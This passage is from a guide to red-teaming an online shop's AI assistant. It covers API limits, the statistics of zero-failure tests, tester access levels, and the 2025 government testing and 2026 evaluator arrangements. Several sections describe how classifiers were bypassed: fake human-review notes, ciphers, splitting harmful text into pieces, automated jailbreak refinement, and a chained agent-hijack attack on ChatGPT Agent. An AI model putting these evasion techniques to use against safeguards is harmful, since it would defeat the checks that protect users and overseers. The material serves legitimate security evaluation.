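Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues note that training in one domain also affects a model's answers in others. If the shop fine-tuned its assistant on old customer conversations, it would have to repeat its tests on unrelated subjects, such as weapons. A tester might also fine-tune a copy to stop it refusing, which shows what the model can do but not what a customer could get from the original. OpenAI's release notes for its GPT-6 models, from September to November 2026, don't mention fine-tuning by customers.

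### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model fails at a task, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the ability or decided not to try. Charnock and colleagues give this as a reason to show evaluators the reasoning. At the shop, the reasoning could also show whether the system prompt or the returns policy led the assistant to offer 50 euros.

Developers can have Anthropic's API omit the model's reasoning or, in a trial feature, replace it with short progress updates between tool calls. An outsider may see only a summary of that reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to detect substituted models from such summaries alone, because users of commercial services rarely see more.

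Providers also restrict what a tester can do with reasoning from earlier in a conversation. By default, accounts created since 31 August 2026 get an error from Claude Fable 5.1 if they send back old reasoning after changing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. This affects a tester who deletes a refund rule halfway through a conversation. Starting a new conversation is the better test anyway, because the old reasoning may repeat the deleted rule.

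### Which restrictions stop attackers?

Removing a feature can stop an attack if no other feature does the same job. Without prefill, for example, an API customer can't write the start of Claude's reply. But honest users lose the feature too. If every API withheld log-probabilities, outsiders couldn't monitor a model for 14 cents a year, the cost that Chauvin and colleagues calculated at GPT-4.1's prices. The cheaper of the two other methods they tested would cost $146. Smaller restrictions can also make tests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, so anyone running a check that needed one token had to pay for 16.

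Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, mainly slow down attacks that need many attempts. The search that got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers took up to 800,000 queries. At 60 queries a minute, sending all 800,000 would take one account about nine days and ten accounts less than a day. At 1,000 a day, it would take one account more than two years. But no practical rate limit stops an attack that works on the first message, as many requests for system prompts do.

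Rate limits often hinder testers more than attackers, because an attacker can stop after one success. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. At one message per attempt, testing 20 kinds of attack would take about 60,000 messages, or 60 days at 1,000 a day. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

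Carlini and colleagues considered a narrower limit, on how many logit-bias queries anyone could send about the same prompt. To enforce it, the provider would have to track queries across all its customers, which creates a privacy risk. If the provider based the limit on the model's width, the limit would also reveal that width, which is meant to stay secret.

Charging for API use also makes an attack more expensive without preventing it. OpenAI moves customers to a higher usage tier once they have bought enough credit, so an attacker with money can get past the limits on lower tiers. A defence that depends on cost weakens when prices fall. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent in July 2026, the same budget bought five times as many attempts.

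API limits can also distort results, because a test program that counts every missing answer as a refusal would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's API returns an error when traffic rises too quickly, when the model is overloaded, or when a customer reaches a spending cap. Since September 2026, the first two have had different error codes. OpenAI's monitoring can also stop a GPT-6 Astra agent's conversation for review.

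Bans work better against university researchers than against criminals, because a criminal can open another account, but a researcher who publishes under their own name can't do so discreetly. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere forbids it explicitly, while the other five forbid using the service to build competing products. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause of that kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The two companies are direct competitors, so the case shows little about how Anthropic would treat an academic, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against the test.

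Identity checks make bans harder to evade because a new email address is no longer enough. OpenAI reserves some specialised models for customers it has approved, including GPT-6 Rosalind for biological research and GPT-5.6 Cyber for authorised security testing. Someone with a stolen account can still get past these controls, and an independent researcher may have more trouble getting approval than a company.

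None of these checks applies to the shop's customers, who reach the model through the shop's account. The provider knows who the shop is, but it can't tell whether 1,000 strange messages came from 1,000 people or from one. If it suspends the account, every customer loses the assistant. The shop therefore needs its own limits for each visitor, and must either exempt the hired tester or allow much more time for the test.

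## What access should testers get, and how should results be read?

Suppose a hired tester sends the shop's assistant 1,000 hostile messages from an ordinary customer's account, and all of them fail. How much the shop learns from this depends on which part of the application stopped each message, and the tester usually can't see that from the chat box.

### What no failures in 1,000 means

Call each test message a probe. The assistant fails a probe when it does something the shop has forbidden, such as promising 400 euros. If it fails each probe independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

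*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. For ten probes, the rule gives an upper bound of 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

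Now suppose the shop's logs show that the input filter stopped 950 of the 1,000 probes and the model refused the other 50.

| Part | Probes that tested it | 95% upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole application | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Model behind the input filter | 50 | 5.8% |
| Output filter | 0 | None |

The output filter had nothing to check, so the test provides no evidence about it. The bounds for the application and the model are consistent, since 5 per cent of the probes reached the model and 5.8 per cent of 5 per cent is about 0.3 per cent. But if an attacker found a wording that always got past the input filter, and the output filter missed the bad replies, as many as one attempt in 17 could succeed.

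Even 0.3 per cent is a high rate when an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, 1,000 more messages of the same kind would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule also requires independent events and a constant probability. Testers often write a few attacks and have software reword them. If the 1,000 probes were 100 versions each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea worked or failed together, the tester would in effect have made only ten attempts. The bound for the application would be 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

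A human attacker breaks the other assumption by reading each refusal and changing the next message. Quarkslab's testers failed 129 times with one approach and succeeded soon after they changed it. McKenzie and colleagues found that older attacks never got past a set of filters, while their own attack did for 71 per cent of requests. Sending more of the older attacks would have lowered the calculated bound without revealing the weakness.

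It helps to count attackers instead of messages. If ten people each spent a day trying to break the assistant in any way they liked, and all failed, the upper bound on a similar person's chance of success in the same amount of time would be 26 per cent. None of the 183 active participants who tested Anthropic's prototype classifiers found a universal jailbreak, which gives a bound of about 1.6 per cent per participant. People with more skill or time might do better.

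The shop also has to decide what to assume when the evidence is thin. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares its starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose the shop will accept a failure rate of 1 per cent and tests at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it presumes the assistant unsafe, it needs 299 probes without a failure to overturn that presumption. If it presumes the assistant safe, a tester who sends 100 probes needs at least four failures to overturn it. No failures in 100 probes would overturn neither presumption, so the shop's starting assumption would decide whether the assistant passed.

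### Why give testers more than attackers have?

One reason is that attackers may later get what they lack today. System prompts often leak, and an employee who leaves the shop may remember the filter rules. If the tester has already attacked the assistant while knowing its system prompt, the shop knows roughly how much harm a leak would do.

Testers also have less time than attackers. A contract may last two weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the assistant stays online. Giving testers extra information can make up for some of the difference. Davies and colleagues needed at least 660,000 queries to get past a classifier when they could see only whether it had flagged a message. A tester who sees the classifier's score can tell which changes are helping and should need far fewer queries.

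Deeper access also helps the shop fix what the tester finds. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can't study input and output filters separately from the rest of a system. If the assistant promises 400 euros, a customer sees only the promise, while a tester who can see the prompt, the retrieved passages and the tool log may be able to trace it to an old returns policy. Access can also correct false alarms, a benefit Charnock and colleagues list. A tester who thinks they have extracted a secret rule can compare it with the real prompt and find out within a minute whether the model made it up.

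Cen and Alur are more cautious. They agree that black-box access isn't always enough, because it doesn't show a developer's intentions or working practices. But they consider it the essential minimum and think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Black-box tests are cheaper, can be reused after the developer changes the underlying technology, and reveal fewer secrets. Their results also definitely come from the system under test, whereas the shop's engineer might show the tester a prompt that differs from the one used on the website.

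This is a good reason to always test through the chat box, but a weak reason to test only there. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The shop's tester should therefore keep some probes secret from the engineer.

### What government testers received in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their accounts are Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

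| | Anthropic, to both bodies | OpenAI, to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded | Versions with certain guardrails removed |
| Safeguards | Prototypes before release | Prototypes, and some protections switched off on request |
| Feedback during attacks | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations |
| Documents | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules | Internal policy on biological misuse |

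OpenAI also turned off the system that bans abusive accounts, so AISI's testers could continue after setting off alarms that would have stopped a real attacker.

At Anthropic, the testers attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers. False notes claiming that a person had already reviewed the material could get it past an early classifier. The testers also got through by using ciphers and by splitting harmful text into pieces that looked innocent in a longer passage. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguard architecture instead of blocking only that attack. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

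AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described product configurations that let harmful material in or out without a moderation check. AISI found these by testing the product end to end, and separate tests of the classifiers might well have missed them. OpenAI says that by the later rounds, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned.

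CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the design, and it later attacked the released version. It found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

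Nearly all of this comes from the companies whose products the testers examined. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms CAISI's role. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings.

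Anthropic concluded that deeper access makes testing more effective. That is plausible, but neither company compared its testers with an equally skilled team that had only ordinary access. The government teams were also unusually expert, had months to work and often talked to the developers. Any of these advantages could explain part of their success.

The experiment by McKenzie and colleagues comes closer to a comparison, because their attack succeeded about twice as often when they could see which stage had blocked a request as when they had to develop it on a stand-in system. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which attacks on a model's internal state revealed dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts had not. To measure how much disclosing an application's system prompt helps testers, a company could randomly assign them to work with or without it, give both groups equal time,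 and count the distinct flaws each group found. It would then have to try to reproduce every flaw from a customer's account, since some might appear only under test conditions.

### Unrealistic findings, leaks and staff time

A drawback of deep access is that testers may find attacks no real attacker could carry out. OpenAI says AISI found some failures that would be much harder to discover without deep access and expertise. A company with little money for security could waste it on such failures.

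The objection is stronger for some kinds of access than for others. An outsider may well obtain a system prompt, so an attack that needs one is realistic. A customer can't switch off the shop's output filter, although someone might find a wording that gets past it. Testing without account bans also exaggerates what one person can do, but less so if attackers can open new accounts cheaply. Testers should therefore record which privilege each attack needed and whether it still works without that privilege.

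Leaks are a more serious concern. Charnock and colleagues warn that a list of classifier weaknesses would help criminals, that a dishonest evaluator could misuse an unprotected model, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. They think companies can manage these risks with methods that other industries already use:

- accounts that expire automatically and open only what each person needs
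- records of every file and action
- secure reading rooms, with escorts where necessary
- confidentiality agreements
- interfaces that let evaluators run tests on a model without copying its weights

More simply, the shop can give the tester a copy of the assistant with invented customers and orders. The tester can then read every log without seeing a real customer's address.

Confidentiality can also hide evidence about a model's risk. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), an unnamed person who knew of past dealings with the companies said that the information needed to judge this risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which can lead to arguments and redactions. Two other unnamed sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Measures under discussion included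 having company employees watch the evaluators at work.

Deep access takes staff time as well. OpenAI built custom configurations for AISI and met its team about once a week, while Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate an evaluation and using standard terms, so that evaluations don't each begin with a long negotiation. At the shop, the engineer might need a day to build a test copy whose filters can be switched on and off, but without it the tester could easily spend longer guessing which part of the system had refused.

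### "Appropriate" access in the EU

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't specify which kinds of access meet each standard. They match the three standards to their own access levels, AL1 to AL3. By their reading, best practice might be enough for a minor model update, while a release with much greater abilities might call for the state of the art.

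That is the researchers' proposal, so a company could sign the Code and still argue for something narrower. The Code is more specific about time and sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may keep changing its model during those weeks and release a version quite different from the one the evaluators tested.

The Code is for companies that develop models. It may lead the shop's provider to test its model more thoroughly, but it gives the shop's tester no right to see the provider's filters and doesn't cover the shop's prompt, documents or payment system.

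### The evaluator terms of late 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluators are assessing the companies' models and safety practices, a much broader job than testing one application, but the terms show what companies will currently agree to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements are public in some detail.

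| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Comparable to an employee's | No veto for Anthropic, which can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed rules | Public reports, and the right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |

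Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe the terms for METR, and Apollo Research's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes the terms for Apollo. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce accepts no payment.

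OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In September, Anthropic announced a similar partnership with the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

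Still, testers have gained more rights to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR disclosed this at the top of the text, along with the versions of the model it had received, so readers could take both into account. Transluce will go further by publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A shop that hires a tester could agree to the same terms in one paragraph of the contract.

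### A test plan for the shop assistant

The tester should start with the least access, because they can't forget the system prompt once they have read it. Before the first message, the tester and the shop agree on what counts as a failure. Three failures would be enough here: promising more than 50 euros, disclosing a staff note, and disclosing another customer's order. The engineer freezes the versions of the model, prompt and documents, and builds a test copy with invented data and a payment system that moves no money.

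In the outsider test, the tester has a customer's account and no other information. The tester runs a fixed set of 300 varied probes for each kind of failure. If none succeeded, the result would support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate of such probes. The tester also spends several days attacking freely and adapting to the replies, since the fixed set can't represent an attacker who adapts. The engineer keeps the logs but doesn't show them to the tester.

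The shop then gives the tester the system prompt. The tester repeats the fixed probes to check whether the assistant has changed in the meantime, then writes new attacks aimed at particular sentences in the prompt. The tester also deletes the refund rule from the test copy to see whether the payment system enforces the limit. By comparing the new attacks with the earlier ones, the shop can estimate how much harm a leak of the prompt would do, though the tester will also have improved with practice.

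Next, the engineer switches off the filters one at a time, then both together, while the tester sends the same messages in new conversations. Suppose 400 of these messages ask in various ways for a staff note, and the results look like this:

| Input filter | Output filter | Messages that revealed a staff note |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 of 400 |
| Off | On | 2 of 400 |
| On | Off | 4 of 400 |
| Off | Off | 40 of 400 |

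If the tester had stopped after the first three rows, the model might have seemed reliable. The last row shows that it reveals a note one time in ten, and that each filter catches most of what the other would miss. The input filter let through four of the 40 successful attacks, and the output filter let through two. If the filters' errors were independent, about one message in 2,000 would produce a leak, and a run of 400 messages would show no leak 82 per cent of the time. An attacker who found a wording that fooled both filters would succeed about once in ten attempts.

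The shop would do better to stop the search from retrieving staff notes for customers than to try to improve the filters. The shop can't switch off any filters the provider runs, so even the last row may make the model look safer than it is.

The tester then uses a pair of customer accounts and a pair of supplier accounts to check whether either account in a pair can reach the other's data. This stage includes the canary documents and direct calls to the order lookup.

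Finally, the tester repeats every finding from a customer's or supplier's account, with both filters on and no access to the logs. An attack may still work because the tester used the system prompt only to think of the message, which any customer could type. Another may fail because it works only while a filter is off, which means the shop has found a weakness that the filter currently protects. The shop should fix the attacks that work from ordinary accounts first, but record the others too, because a new way past the filter would expose them.

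Each repeat needs enough attempts, because an attack that fails 30 times in a row under ordinary access could still have a success rate as high as 9.5 per cent. After the engineer fixes a flaw, the tester should rerun the original attack along with new variations the engineer hasn't seen.

### What the report has to state

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. For the shop, a usable report would state:

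- the kinds of attacker the tester represented, and what counted as a failure
- for each stage, which parts the tester could observe, read, change or switch off
- what access the tester asked for and didn't get
- the dates, the model's exact version and host, the settings, and the versions of the prompt, filters and documents
- how many messages the tester sent, how many separate ideas they came from, and whether the tester adapted them to the replies
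- how many messages reached each component, with errors and missing replies counted separately from refusals
- who or what judged the replies, and how often a person checked those judgements
- the number of failures and the upper bound for each component, including those that the test never reached
- which findings worked again with ordinary access, and in how many attempts
- who paid, who could edit the text, and whether anything left out would change the conclusions

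METR's practice is a good model for the last item. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks of AI agents used inside four AI companies, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The shop may also need two versions of its own report, one for the engineer with the exact messages that worked and one for a customer or insurer with only the conclusions and the conditions of the test.

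A report should also say when its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The 0.3 per cent bound would lapse as soon as the engineer edited the prompt or the provider moved the shop to a new model. Evidence that the payment system rejects every refund above 50 euros would remain valid until someone changed the payment code.
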